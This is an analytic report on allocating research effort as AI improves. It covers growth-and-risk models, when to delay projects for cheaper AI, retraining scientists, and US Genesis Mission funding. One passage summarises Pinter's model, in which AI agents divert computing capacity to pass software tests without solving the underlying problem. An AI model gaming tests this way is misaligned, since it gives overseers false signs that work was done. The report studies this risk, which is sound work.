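Suppose the world has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until technology makes it safe, which would take 50 years at the present pace. The total risk is about 39 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the total risk would fall to 22 percent. If progress stopped, catastrophe would be certain in the long run.

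This example assumes that the future will be safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason to expect safety, which is that richer societies are willing to pay more for it. Suppose risk doubles when technology doubles, but falls by three quarters when society gives up half of its potential consumption. If technology improves fourfold, society can give up that half, keep the risk unchanged and still consume twice as much as before.

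If η is high enough, people will choose to reduce the risk rather than hold it steady, so risk rises while they are poor and falls once they are rich. A high η makes Jones's planner unwilling to risk lives for extra growth, which weakens the case for speed. But it also makes a rich society more careful, which gives people worried about long-term survival a reason to get rich sooner.

In the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces total risk.

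The argument for faster progress is much weaker for step risk. If every new technology carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, developing the same technologies sooner doesn't change the total risk, while stopping avoids the risk from those not yet developed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, for example because developers skip tests, faster progress increases the total risk.

The argument also assumes that progress speeds up everywhere at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. AI could create this kind of imbalance if it writes better training code long before it helps governments regulate or safety researchers understand models.

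In Gan's model, slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow but also adds months of state risk. Under Gan's main assumptions, the benefit of the extra time is more than five times the harm from the extra exposure. If safety research were a tenth as productive as assumed, the harm would exceed the benefit, and faster capability research would lower the total risk. The two effects are equal when safety research is about 16 percent as productive as assumed.

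The disagreement about speed therefore comes down to a few assumptions:

| Assumption | Faster progress is safer if | Slower progress is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of danger | Technologies people already have | New and more powerful AI |
| Main source of safety | Later inventions and greater wealth | Time and dedicated safety research |
| What speeds up | All technologies together | AI capabilities ahead of safety |
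| Danger after the fast period | Falls towards zero | Stays high unless people prepare first |

A planner can move research towards safety despite these uncertainties, because doing so can reduce the danger whether overall progress is fast or slow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI is near, spending a few years developing protective technologies first could be quite valuable.

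### Why companies may invest too much in AI

If companies don't pay for the harm their AI does to others, as Golub pointed out, they may invest too much in it. Pinter (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, models this problem in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*.

In Pinter's model, companies buy computing capacity and let AI agents decide how to use it. The agents pursue partly profits and partly a misleading measure of success, such as passing a software test without solving the problem behind it, so they may divert some capacity from useful work. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance of an accident that destroys part of everyone's output.

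Markets partly limit this behaviour. When agents do less useful work, companies hire fewer people and wages fall. The remaining useful work then becomes more profitable, which gives agents a reason to do more of it. But a higher risk of an accident makes future profits less certain without reducing the agents' reward for passing tests, so agents divert more effort from useful work to passing tests.

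A company that buys more capacity ignores three effects on others. The purchase helps push up wages, which makes useful work less attractive to every agent. The extra diversion raises the risk of an accident, and the higher risk leads other companies' agents to divert more. Under the conditions Pinter sets out, society would be better off if all companies bought slightly less.

This doesn't justify a tax on all AI investment. In another example, Pinter divides the economy into software companies and device companies, and the market invests too little in AI for device production. More AI there makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so software agents do more useful work. Total diversion falls, and society gains from the extra investment.

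Pinter also finds that companies can make society better off by moving some spending from AI capacity to checking what their agents do, as long as they all do it together. If they spend more on checks without buying less capacity, wages rise and cancel part of the benefit.

Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values for the one-sector version, and their central estimates imply little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, since nobody has measured these values and the models were judging the behaviour of systems like themselves. The theory gives planners a reason to check whether companies are investing too much, but they can't use it to work out by how much.

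## What should start now, and what should wait for better AI?

The best time to start a project depends on whether better AI will shorten it. If AI does most of the work, starting later can mean finishing sooner, because next year's AI will do more for the same money. If the work depends on patients, animals or construction, waiting usually just delays the result.

### When waiting saves time

Scientists have faced this problem before, with ordinary computers. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, calculated how long researchers should wait before buying a computer for a large calculation. The argument is sound, although they wrote the paper partly as a joke.

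Suppose a project would take T years with today's technology, and the speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of k a year. The project must keep the technology it starts with, as when a laboratory spends its whole budget on one computer. If it starts after s years, it finishes after:

s + T × e^(−ks)

Another day of waiting is worthwhile as long as it shortens the work by more than a day. The best wait is therefore:

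ln(kT) / k

Waiting makes sense only if kT is greater than 1. Otherwise the project should start at once. After the best wait, the work takes 1/k years, whatever the project's original size, so a project is worth starting today only if it would take 1/k years or less.

In 1999 the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months, so waiting made sense only for calculations that would take longer than 1/k, or about 26 months. If researchers waited a year before starting a 41.2-month calculation, they could finish it only about three months sooner.

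### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

AI is getting cheaper much faster than computers did. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

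If the time a project takes falls 13-fold each year, k is about 2.56 and the longest project worth starting today is 4.7 months. A two-year project should start in 7.6 months. It will then take 4.7 months, so it finishes about one year from now instead of two.

The price doesn't fall at a constant rate, though. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall decline of between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. The waiting rule gives these results at different rates:

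| Yearly fall in cost | Longest project worth starting today | Best wait for a two-year project | Project finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (computers in 1999) | 26 months | None | 24 months |
| 4.7-fold | 7.8 months | 8.8 months | 16.5 months |
| 13-fold | 4.7 months | 7.6 months | 12.3 months |
| 75-fold | 2.8 months | 6.0 months | 8.8 months |

The best length of time to wait before starting a two-year project is nearly the same in the last three rows, even though the rates are very different. A planner who knows only that AI is getting cheaper quickly can therefore choose a reasonable starting date, but the time saved is much harder to predict.

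Waiting is also a bet that the trend will continue. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the same rule to scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If AI stopped getting cheaper as soon as the planner began to wait, the two-year project would finish 7.6 months late. If the 13-fold trend continued, it would finish almost 12 months early. If these are the only two possibilities, waiting saves time on average when the trend has more than about a 40 percent chance of continuing. A planner who checked prices every month could stop waiting sooner and lose less time.

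### The price of a benchmark score is not the price of research

Research projects may lack the known answers and short deadlines of benchmark questions. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, a Spanish article about their work, reports that Epoch AI accepts that companies can tune models to particular tests without improving them as much at real tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including the top two on its index of AI capabilities. None met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

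A research team also has to pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. If AI's price falls 13-fold but the cost of checking stays the same, the project's total cost falls by much less. Some of the fall in AI's price may come from investors covering AI companies' losses. That saves a laboratory money but doesn't reduce the cost to society, so a planner should leave it out of the calculation.

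Even if the cost really falls 13-fold a year, projects don't become 13 times as fast, because extra AI researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.5, speed rises only 3.6-fold a year. The best wait for the two-year project is then 8.8 months, and the project finishes about 18 months from now, instead of 12 without the duplication.

### Projects that can change models midway

The waiting rule assumes that a project must keep using its first model. This is realistic if a laboratory buys its own chips, or if it needs one model to label a large dataset consistently. But many projects can switch to a better model whenever one comes out.

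If the two-year project could upgrade continuously, and its speed kept pace with a 13-fold yearly fall in cost, it would finish in:

ln(1 + kT) / k = 8.5 months

Waiting 7.6 months before starting would delay the finish to 10.9 months, but it would cut spending from 8.5 months to 3.2 at the same monthly budget. For flexible projects, waiting saves money rather than time. A planner in a hurry should start at once and design the project to make switching models easy. If the result isn't urgent, the planner can wait and spend the money elsewhere.

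Starting early also produces partial results, which the formula doesn't include. For example, a team that finds after a month that its question makes no sense can avoid waiting for better AI to work on it.

### Start the slow steps first

Most scientific projects include some work that AI speeds up and some that it doesn't. Suppose a project needs a year of laboratory work and an analysis that would take today's AI a year, and AI gets 13 times faster each year. If the analysis has to come first, the project finishes soonest if the analysis starts after 4.4 months, and it takes about 21 months in total. If the laboratory work can come first, it should start today. The analysis will take less than a month by the time the laboratory work is finished, so the project takes about 13 months.

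With more steps, the planner needs to find the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. A delay on this path delays the whole project. Steps off the path have slack, meaning they can start somewhat late without delaying the project.

Here is a hypothetical programme to test a drug for dementia, before and after AI makes its analysis and design work ten times as fast:

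| Step | Can start | Months now | Months with faster AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target for the drug | At once | 12 | 1.2 |
| Design the drug | After finding a target | 12 | 1.2 |
| Prepare hospitals and find patients | At once | 18 | 18 |
| Treat and follow patients | After both the drug and the hospitals are ready | 60 | 60 |
| Analyse the results | After the follow-up | 6 | 0.6 |
| Whole programme | | 90 | 78.6 |

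AI does 30 months of work in three, but shortens the programme by only about 11 months. Preparing hospitals, which used to have six months of slack, is now on the critical path, so each month's delay there delays the drug by a month. The search for a target and the design of the drug now share more than 15 months of slack.

The planner should therefore start preparing hospitals now and put off the computer work for 15 months. If AI's cost keeps falling 13-fold a year, the wait will make that work about 25 times cheaper without delaying the trial.

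Extra money can't shorten a five-year follow-up, but starting early brings its results sooner. Starting early also helps with building a telescope, measuring a forest over many seasons or training a surgeon. Early starts matter more as everything else speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare faster technological progress to slowing down whatever doesn't accelerate. If the rest of science moved ten times as fast, a five-year trial would hold up research as much as a 50-year trial would today.

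Official procedures can also hold up urgent work. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A possible reason is that the agency had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. AI can't shorten a required notice period, but a government can change the rule before the next emergency, and doing so takes very few resources.

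### Starting early without choosing too early

Better AI might design a better drug, which is a reason not to start a long trial now. In the dementia example, the hospitals won't be ready for 15 months, so the planner can use the AI progress made in that time without delaying the trial. Waiting any longer would delay it.

Suppose the drug would be ready in 6.5 years and something better would replace it 15 years from now. It would help patients for 8.5 years, and a one-year delay would reduce that to 7.5. The delay is worthwhile only if it makes the drug at least 13 percent more likely to work, for example by raising its chance of success from 10 to 11.3 percent. That is a modest gain to expect while AI is improving quickly, but the planner would need another such gain to justify each further year of delay.

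Slow work is a better candidate for starting now if it will be useful whichever idea turns out best. Long-term patient health records and a network of hospitals experienced in running trials can both help test many drugs. A microscope that many fields can use is a safer early investment than an instrument for testing one theory.

Some slow steps may also become faster. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts strong incentives to speed up the physical parts of research as they fall behind the digital parts. For example, if a blood test could predict who will develop dementia, a trial might not need five years of follow-up. Developing and validating such a test takes years, so the planner should start that work now too.

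### Which kinds of work are worth more early?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered this question for people trying to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes. The main reason he gives for waiting is that we are nearsighted about the future. Someone who works on a distant threat may choose the wrong threat or the wrong solution, or do something that later tools would have made easy.

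Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Choosing the right direction early matters because a mistake does more harm the longer it lasts. Training people and improving organisations early gives the benefits more years to accumulate. Raising money and recruiting people can also multiply later effort, and Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to start early because it involves many steps that must happen in order. Ord is least sure how much this last reason matters, because the business examples suggest starting only a couple of years ahead. It matters more when research requires long medical trials.

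Ord informally guesses that when a danger is decades away, research on that specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much if done now rather than later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Ord was using surveys that put roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, but MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that there was a serious chance of AI far smarter than people within a decade.

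A shorter wait changes the advice. A research community that grows by 20 percent a year becomes more than 200 times as large in 30 years, but only 2.5 times as large in five, so recruiting loses much of its advantage over direct work. Nearsightedness also matters less, because the problems are closer and easier to see. But AI tools are improving so quickly that work that takes a researcher a month now may take a day next year. Specific research is therefore most worth doing early when its results will affect decisions before those tools arrive.

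### What can't be left to later AI?

One reason to leave most hard problems to later AI is that it may soon be much better at research than we are. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, on current trends, the number of AI researchers the world can run would grow about 25-fold a year once AI contributes as much research as people do (tenfold from greater efficiency and 2.5-fold from more chips). A later generation of AI could then repeat a year of its predecessors' work in about two weeks.

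MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems can't wait for better AI. A new weapon might appear before there is AI that can help defend against it. Some opportunities close early, such as agreements to share power, which are easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with the most. Early decisions can set precedents that are hard to reverse. Some solutions take a long time to carry out, even if AI can design them in a day, because people have to pass laws, build factories or learn to trust a new institution.

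These reasons favour early work on protection against dangerous technologies. Gan's model puts safety research early in a period of fast AI progress for the same reason. They also favour preparing to use AI's results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing rules that make it needlessly difficult for governments to use advanced AI. For example, an agency that takes three years to approve a new tool should start the process before the tool exists.

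### How much does it cost to move researchers?

When slow tasks become more important, the planner may want more people to do them. But scientists tend to do less influential work when they leave their own subject, a pattern known as the pivot penalty.

Millions of scientific papers and patents provide evidence that work tends to have less impact when researchers change direction. One way to measure a pivot is to compare the journals a new paper cites with those the same scientist cited before. Papers closest to their authors' earlier work become highly cited about three times as often as those furthest from it. This penalty also appears when outside events such as Covid-19 lead scientists to change direction, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because those who move have run out of good ideas. The penalty has grown over the past 50 years.

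*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* follows the same researchers over time and finds that when a researcher becomes one standard deviation more specialised, the citation impact of their papers rises by about 26 percent. The reward is smaller for more experienced researchers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that highly productive scientists change topics less than others during their first 12 years, but more afterwards. Senior scientists may be easier to move to new topics, although success may also be what lets them take the risk.

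Citations aren't the same as value to society, either. A physicist who moves into a neglected field may get fewer citations and still do more good than by staying.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, the economist Kyle Myers (2019) describes a study of how much extra money it takes to draw scientists to a less familiar topic. The study used competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared the wording of scientists' earlier papers with the aims of each competition, then looked at who applied.

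Myers estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change the content of their research by 30 percent. In *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Dinerstein (2019) gives the example of a scientist who develops a vaccine for one virus switching to a vaccine for another, using the same approach and the same kind of laboratory animal. According to the abstract of an earlier draft of Myers's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), even a small change requires four times as much funding, or another $1 million a year.

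Topic matters far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 percent of scientists whose work best matches the topic has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A planner will therefore get the most applicants from people who already work on almost the same thing.

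Myers tested whether the grants changed what scientists did by comparing applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more and their work moved closer to the topic of the grant, but both effects faded after four to five years. Short grants seem to redirect scientists only temporarily.

The $4 million isn't all a cost of switching, because the scientist spends it on research. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, finds that targeted grants may be worth the extra expense because they attract more productive scientists. The figure reflects what scientists want to study as well as what they are able to study, so they might move for less if AI made their present work less rewarding. Gautheron (2023) finds that the effort of learning a new field shapes where high-energy physicists move, so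 scientists might move further if AI made learning easier.

### Retraining people or buying compute?

If the cost of AI analysis keeps falling 13-fold a year, analysis that costs $4 million today will cost about $300,000 next year. Retraining a scientist will probably cost about as much next year as it does now, and waiting would delay the scientist's readiness by a year. A planner who needs both should usually pay for the retraining first and buy most of the AI analysis when the new team is ready to use it.

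Retraining a scientist is worthwhile only if the new skills stay useful for long enough. Suppose a scientist produces half as much as usual during two years of retraining, and afterwards does work worth 50 percent more than before. The lost year of output takes two more years to recover, so the new skills must still be needed more than four years after the retraining starts. If a biologist retrains to write analysis software, those skills could easily be obsolete by then, whereas skills in running clinical trials are more likely to still be needed because AI will probably take longer to become capable of that work.

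The planner can also leave experienced scientists where they are. New students have no speciality to give up, but they need years of training, so the planner should fund student places in slow fields early. Technicians may learn to use one piece of equipment much faster than a scientist can learn a whole subject. Giving existing specialists more staff and equipment requires no retraining. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that dividing current resources better among researchers could benefit science as much as increasing total research budgets by about 40 percent, but they find that it is hard to predict which researchers have too much and which have too little.

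Planners should still spend some compute early, using today's AI to work out which trials to prepare and which skills will be scarce, because mistakes about these are expensive to correct. Countries also have to start building power stations and data centres years before they need them. A laboratory that rents its compute can wait for a cheaper model, but only if somebody else has already built the capacity to run it.

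## How do governments and laboratories allocate now, and how well do they choose?

The Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI, is a good case for comparing a planner's advice with real decisions. President Trump launched it in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge because it runs 17 national laboratories and some of the country's largest supercomputers. The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

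Darío Gil, who directs the mission, applies this aim to all US research and development, public and private. He put the total at $1 trillion a year, according to MeriTalk, a government technology outlet. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that when a congressman asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright how the department would measure success, Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or getting $2 trillion worth of research for $1 trillion.

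Doubling research productivity is hard because it has been falling. If the trend that Bloom and colleagues measured continued, a unit of effort would achieve about a third less in ten years than it does now. AI would then have to make research about three times as productive as it would otherwise be to reach twice today's level.

To double research output in Benjamin Jones's model, AI would have to make tasks that account for about 29 percent of research spending practically free. That share would rise to half if laboratories didn't move the savings to their remaining tasks. Both figures assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5.

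### Where the money comes from

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies for the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts more than 15 agencies, while FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 20. The Defense Department expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

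According to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026), eleven companies have added $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, together about 70 percent of the total.

Even if the agencies and companies spent all of this in a single year, it would be less than 1 percent of US research spending. The mission can double research productivity only if researchers funded by the other 99 percent also adopt its tools.

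The companies' contributions are also worth less to science than the same amount of cash, because computing credits can't pay for technicians or mouse colonies, which are what researchers in many fields lack. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, is putting its share into slower work. FedScoop reports that the NSF will spend more than $400 million on 20 test beds for experiments and $100 million on datasets that AI can learn from.

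Gil told the MeriTalk audience that he wants to give researchers so much compute that it never limits them. A planner wouldn't go that far, because scientists with free chips would use them until the last hour of computing was worth almost nothing, even when a hospital or a business could have used that hour well.

### How did the department choose its challenges?

The department built the mission around a list of national challenges. In February 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) described them as "lighthouse challenges" that the national laboratories would try to solve with AI. The first list had 26, including fusion energy, the electricity grid, water supplies and nuclear waste clean-up. By July it had grown to 33, although some of the additions are parts of earlier challenges.

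Most of the original 26 challenges came from projects the laboratories were already working on, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The nuclear power challenge, for example, builds on computer models of reactors at Idaho National Laboratory.

Choosing this way lets work begin at once, because the staff, data and equipment already exist, and few scientists have to change subject. But it identifies what the laboratories can do rather than what is holding science back. If a field's main bottleneck is a tool that no national laboratory has ever tried to build, it is unlikely to appear on the list.

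IFP wants the department to narrow its list of 26 challenges and give each a measurable goal. It points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the executive order compares the mission, had only one goal. Some of the challenges already have measurable goals. For example, the nuclear power challenge aims to halve reactor construction time and cut operating costs by more than 50 percent.

The case for fewer challenges is weaker than that comparison suggests. Suppose the department divided its first $294 million of research awards equally, all challenges were equally valuable, and λ were 0.5, so that four times the money doubled progress. If it funded five challenges instead of 26, each of the five would progress about 2.3 times as fast, but total progress would fall by more than half. Five would beat 26 only if each challenge cost more than about $9.5 million to set up, out of the $11.3 million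 that each of the 26 would get.

Setting up a large laboratory partnership is expensive, so this is possible. Dropping the least valuable challenges would also help. IFP's stronger argument is that Congress will find it easier to keep paying for a few results that voters can understand. But members of Congress also want money for laboratories in their own states, which makes it hard to drop any challenge.

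More than 5,000 teams applied for the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission awards. The department had chosen 278 projects by July and 297 by October, fewer than 6 percent of the proposals. The latest round gave 12 larger projects a total of $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

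The number of strong applications may be a sign that the programme should grow, as Wright concluded, but applications also increase when other grants disappear. A better test would compare teams that narrowly won with teams that narrowly lost, much as Myers did with NIH grants. The department has thousands of rejected proposals, so it could start collecting this evidence now.

The department may also have less expert advice than it used to. Its scientific advisory committee is now smaller, and *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026) reports scientists' concern that the committee may not be equipped to plan the future of the physical sciences. Narrow expertise is especially dangerous when choosing among fields, because people tend to see the bottlenecks in their own field most clearly.

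### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, has accused the mission of imposing a "Genesis tax" on the department's other research. Wright replied, in the exchange AIP reported, that the mission takes no money from these programmes because AI tools help every scientific field. Gil has also rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

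IFP's account partly supports Foster. Most of the money for the awards comes from the department's ordinary annual budget or from funds that the national laboratories control themselves, so money spent on Genesis awards isn't available for other grants. But many Genesis projects continue work that the department was already funding, so some of the money that appears to have been diverted still supports the same work.

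The most specific complaint comes from nuclear physicists. Their petition, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, reports that the department told researchers to expect most research budgets in the field to fall by a third in fiscal 2026, although Congress had given nuclear physics a strong budget overall. The petitioners blame both the lack of separate funding for Genesis and the department's reading of an instruction from Congress to prioritize running its facilities, so Genesis may explain only part of the cut. Their explanation should be treated with some caution because they stand to lose money.

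Wright is correct that AI tools can help nuclear physicists, but the field still needs people to use the tools and experiments to use them on. Suppose a field depends equally on analysis and experiments, with σ at 0.5, and AI makes its analysis ten times as productive. Progress rises by 82 percent if the experiments continue as before, but by only 25 percent if experiments fall by a third. Both sides could then claim to be right, because the field would be moving faster than before but would have lost most of the gain AI could have produced.

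The administration has proposed much larger cuts for fiscal 2027. According to a budget analysis published by the Association of American Universities, the proposal would cut the Energy Department's major science research programmes by $890 million, or 34 percent, sparing only fusion among the major disciplines. The administration also asked Congress to cut the NSF from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu (*Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, 2026) that he welcomed the Genesis awards but worried that they came alongside such a large cut. The NSF responded that its work and the Energy Department's are complementary.

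Gil defended the proposed cuts by saying that AI is making research more efficient and that private investors are covering more of the gap, according to Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026).

The efficiency argument for cutting research budgets is backwards, because the same cut loses more progress when AI makes research more productive. If AI makes each research dollar three times as productive, a 34 percent cut loses slightly more progress than the entire programme used to produce. The country could perhaps tolerate that loss, since it might still make more progress than before. But in the models of saving, the best share of income to spend on research usually stays the same or rises slightly as research becomes more productive.

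The argument about private money is stronger for some research than for others. Investors will pay for a reactor design they can sell, but they have little reason to pay for measurements that everybody can use. Even in fusion, private money may not cover the slowest steps. Semafor quotes Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, as saying that the United States has funded the basic science well but is far behind China in backing construction of the first commercial-scale plants. In October his company won a Genesis award to build a computer model of its demonstration device. Mumgaard would benefit from public money for construction, but if he is right, better models will not give his company all the help it needs.

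The change in priorities is already affecting what scientists propose. Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, describes how Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January that the programme behind a grant he was trying to renew was ending. His laboratory was already using AI to design genomes, so he wrote a proposal about that work and won Genesis money. A biologist whose next step was three years of laboratory experiments would have found this much harder. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describes the July announcement as one of the clearest signs of a wider shift in federal science money towards AI projects and individual researchers.

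Congress could settle much of the dispute by giving Genesis its own money, but as of late November 2026 it hadn't. Both chambers had rejected a $1.2 billion request for a new office of AI and quantum computing, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, while a Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits what the mission can do. A planner would ask Congress to set the Genesis budget together with the budgets it draws on, because the value of each depends on the size of the other.

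### A different approach in Europe

The European Union has put more emphasis on general resources for scientists. In its 2025 strategy for AI in science, the European Commission planned €600 million to give researchers more access to computing power, and €58 million to train and attract scientists who can use it. The Commission also promised to help researchers find and fill important gaps in their data.

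This avoids having officials guess which of 33 problems AI will solve, and scientists can change direction as AI improves. But nobody is responsible for finishing anything. If a field needs chemists, hospitals and data centres to work together for ten years, access to a supercomputer won't bring them together. The two approaches suit different bottlenecks, so a planner would probably want some of each. Like Genesis, the European plan relies heavily on computing and risks giving scientists more of what AI is already making plentiful.

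### How AI companies divide their compute

Private companies control much more AI computing power than these public programmes. IFP puts industry's recent investment in new data centres at over $100 billion and suggests the government may do more good by coordinating than by trying to compete.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on serving customers. Research's share was about 70 percent, above the level at which compute for safety would come out of capability research in Gan's main scenario. The split has probably changed since, because far more people now use and pay for AI.

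A company will usually move chips to whichever use it expects to be most profitable. This resembles the marginal rule, but it maximises the company's profit rather than society's welfare. We can also infer little from it about how much compute goes to science, because a customer might be using compute to help design a vaccine, while a company might be using its research compute to make its chatbot more entertaining. To compare the companies' choices with a planner's, we would need to know what customers do with the compute they buy.

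The companies' gifts to public science are small compared with their own research spending. OpenAI's $200 million pledge to Genesis is about 4 percent of what it spent on research compute in 2024.

### Why companies choose differently from a planner

Companies ignore most of the benefits that their discoveries bring to others, so they underinvest in methods they expect rivals to copy, even if the copying is good for everyone else. Liu and Ma estimate that a better division of US research would be worth about 8 percent of consumption every year, which is one measure of the loss from ignoring these benefits.

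They can also invest too much, when several of them chase the same prize. Suppose the first company to develop a certain product earns $10 billion, which is also its value to society. Each team costs $1 billion and has an independent 50 percent chance of success, and if several teams succeed, each is equally likely to have been first:

| Number of teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected benefit to society after costs | Expected profit per team |
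|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 3 | 87.5% | $5.75 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 6 | 98.4% | $3.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 9 | 99.8% | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 10 | 99.9% | About zero | Just below zero |

A planner would fund three teams, because a fourth would cost $1 billion and raise the expected value of success by only about $0.6 billion. But nine companies would enter, because each hopes to take the prize from the others. The race would waste more than 80 percent of the possible gain.

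Spillovers lead companies to do too little research, but races can lead them to do too much, so we can't assume that the market underfunds all research. If the product were worth $100 billion to society but earned the winner only $10 billion, a planner would fund six teams, which is still fewer than nine. The same company could easily spend too much on the race to build the leading chatbot and too little on tools that every laboratory needs.

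Ideas far from existing knowledge are also at a disadvantage because they take longer to pay off, and companies usually discount later profits more than a planner would. A dollar earned in 20 years is worth about 6 cents today if discounted at 15 percent a year, compared with about 38 cents at 5 percent.

AI can make this problem worse by speeding up the work closest to what is already known. Suppose a scientist can choose between a familiar project that takes six months and brings 5 units of personal reward, and an unfamiliar one that takes a year and brings 20. The unfamiliar project brings twice as much reward per month. If AI cuts the familiar project to one month but can't help with the unfamiliar one, familiar work then brings three times as much reward per month. If the unfamiliar project would also have opened up a new field worth 60 units to other people, society loses when the scientist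 switches.

Academic incentives could produce this effect even if researchers are neither greedy nor lazy, because universities reward papers and citations, and AI can help people produce both quickly. The narrower range of topics in AI-assisted papers fits this explanation, but it could also arise because AI became useful in a few topics first.

Public money can correct the problem if funders spend it where companies won't. IFP recommends funding basic science, secret research and problems that need national coordination, such as the electricity grid. Genesis does some of this. One of its October awards will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, which could benefit any biologist. But the department required large teams to include a private partner, and Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profit groups in the July awards. Private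 partners bring skills and chips that public scientists lack, but they have less reason to join the projects that most need public money.

### Can anyone tell which researchers deserve more?

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) gives reasons to doubt our assumption so far that a well-meaning funder could recognise the best use of its money. The paper studies professors at about 150 leading US institutions and tries to estimate how much each one could achieve with more money or time.

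Research productivity is hard to measure directly because there is no agreed unit of knowledge. One survey therefore asked professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. If two professors have the same salary, duties and grants, but one would give up $20,000 for an extra $100,000 grant and the other only $5,000, the first probably expects to do more with the money.

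The survey can't show whether that professor is right, because it measures beliefs and the choices were hypothetical. A confident scientist might overestimate the value of the next experiment. But the estimates rise with publications, citations and grants, which is some evidence that they reflect more than confidence.

These estimates imply that, among people in similar fields and positions, a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 29 times as productive as one at the 10th. More productive researchers tend to get more money, but a researcher's budget differs from the model's recommendation by an average of about $70,000 a year, half the average research budget.

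Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that dividing the same resources better would raise scientific output by about 160 percent. They equate this to a budget increase of about 40 percent, or some $13 billion a year across the professors their survey represents. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because in their model 40 percent more money and 40 percent more research time would raise a scientist's output by only 40 percent. Matching a 160 percent gain with that budget increase would seem to require scientists to spend far more time on research as well. The researchers describe their results as plausible upper bounds, and the 40 percent budget equivalent is the safer figure to use.

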